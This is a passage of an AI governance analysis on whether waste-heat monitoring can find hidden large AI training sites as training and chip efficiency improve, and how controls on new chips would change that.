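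### Will dangerous training still need a large site?

On a favorable reading, heat monitoring constrains anyone who wants to train a very large model in one place. A site that must get rid of 100 MW or more of heat can be built only in some locations and requires conspicuous construction. Using smaller sites instead is slower, more expensive and harder to keep secret. Monitoring can therefore be useful even if it never finds a hidden site, provided that it makes violations slower and more expensive.

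Waste heat may be falling too fast for searches to keep finding hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that training methods become about 3 times as efficient each year and chips about 1.6 times. If both trends continued, the power needed to reach a given level of AI capability would fall almost fivefold a year. A training run that needs 100 MW today would need 10 MW in about 18 months and 1 MW in about three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that efforts to find hidden sites will fail before the other parts of enforcement do.

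Controls on new chips would slow this decline. If they worked, a hidden site would have only the chips its operator kept back when the agreement began, and those chips would not become more efficient. Better training methods alone would take about two years to bring 100 MW down to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that with such controls, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, when the sites would be largest and warmest.

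The two readings also depend on different assumptions about the danger. If the worry is a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, thermal monitoring eventually becomes useless because training a model to reach that capability produces less and less heat. Large sites may matter for longer if the worry is a secret program that overtakes everyone else, because, as Scher and Thiergart observe, whoever has the most computing power can still train the most capable models when better methods are available to everyone.
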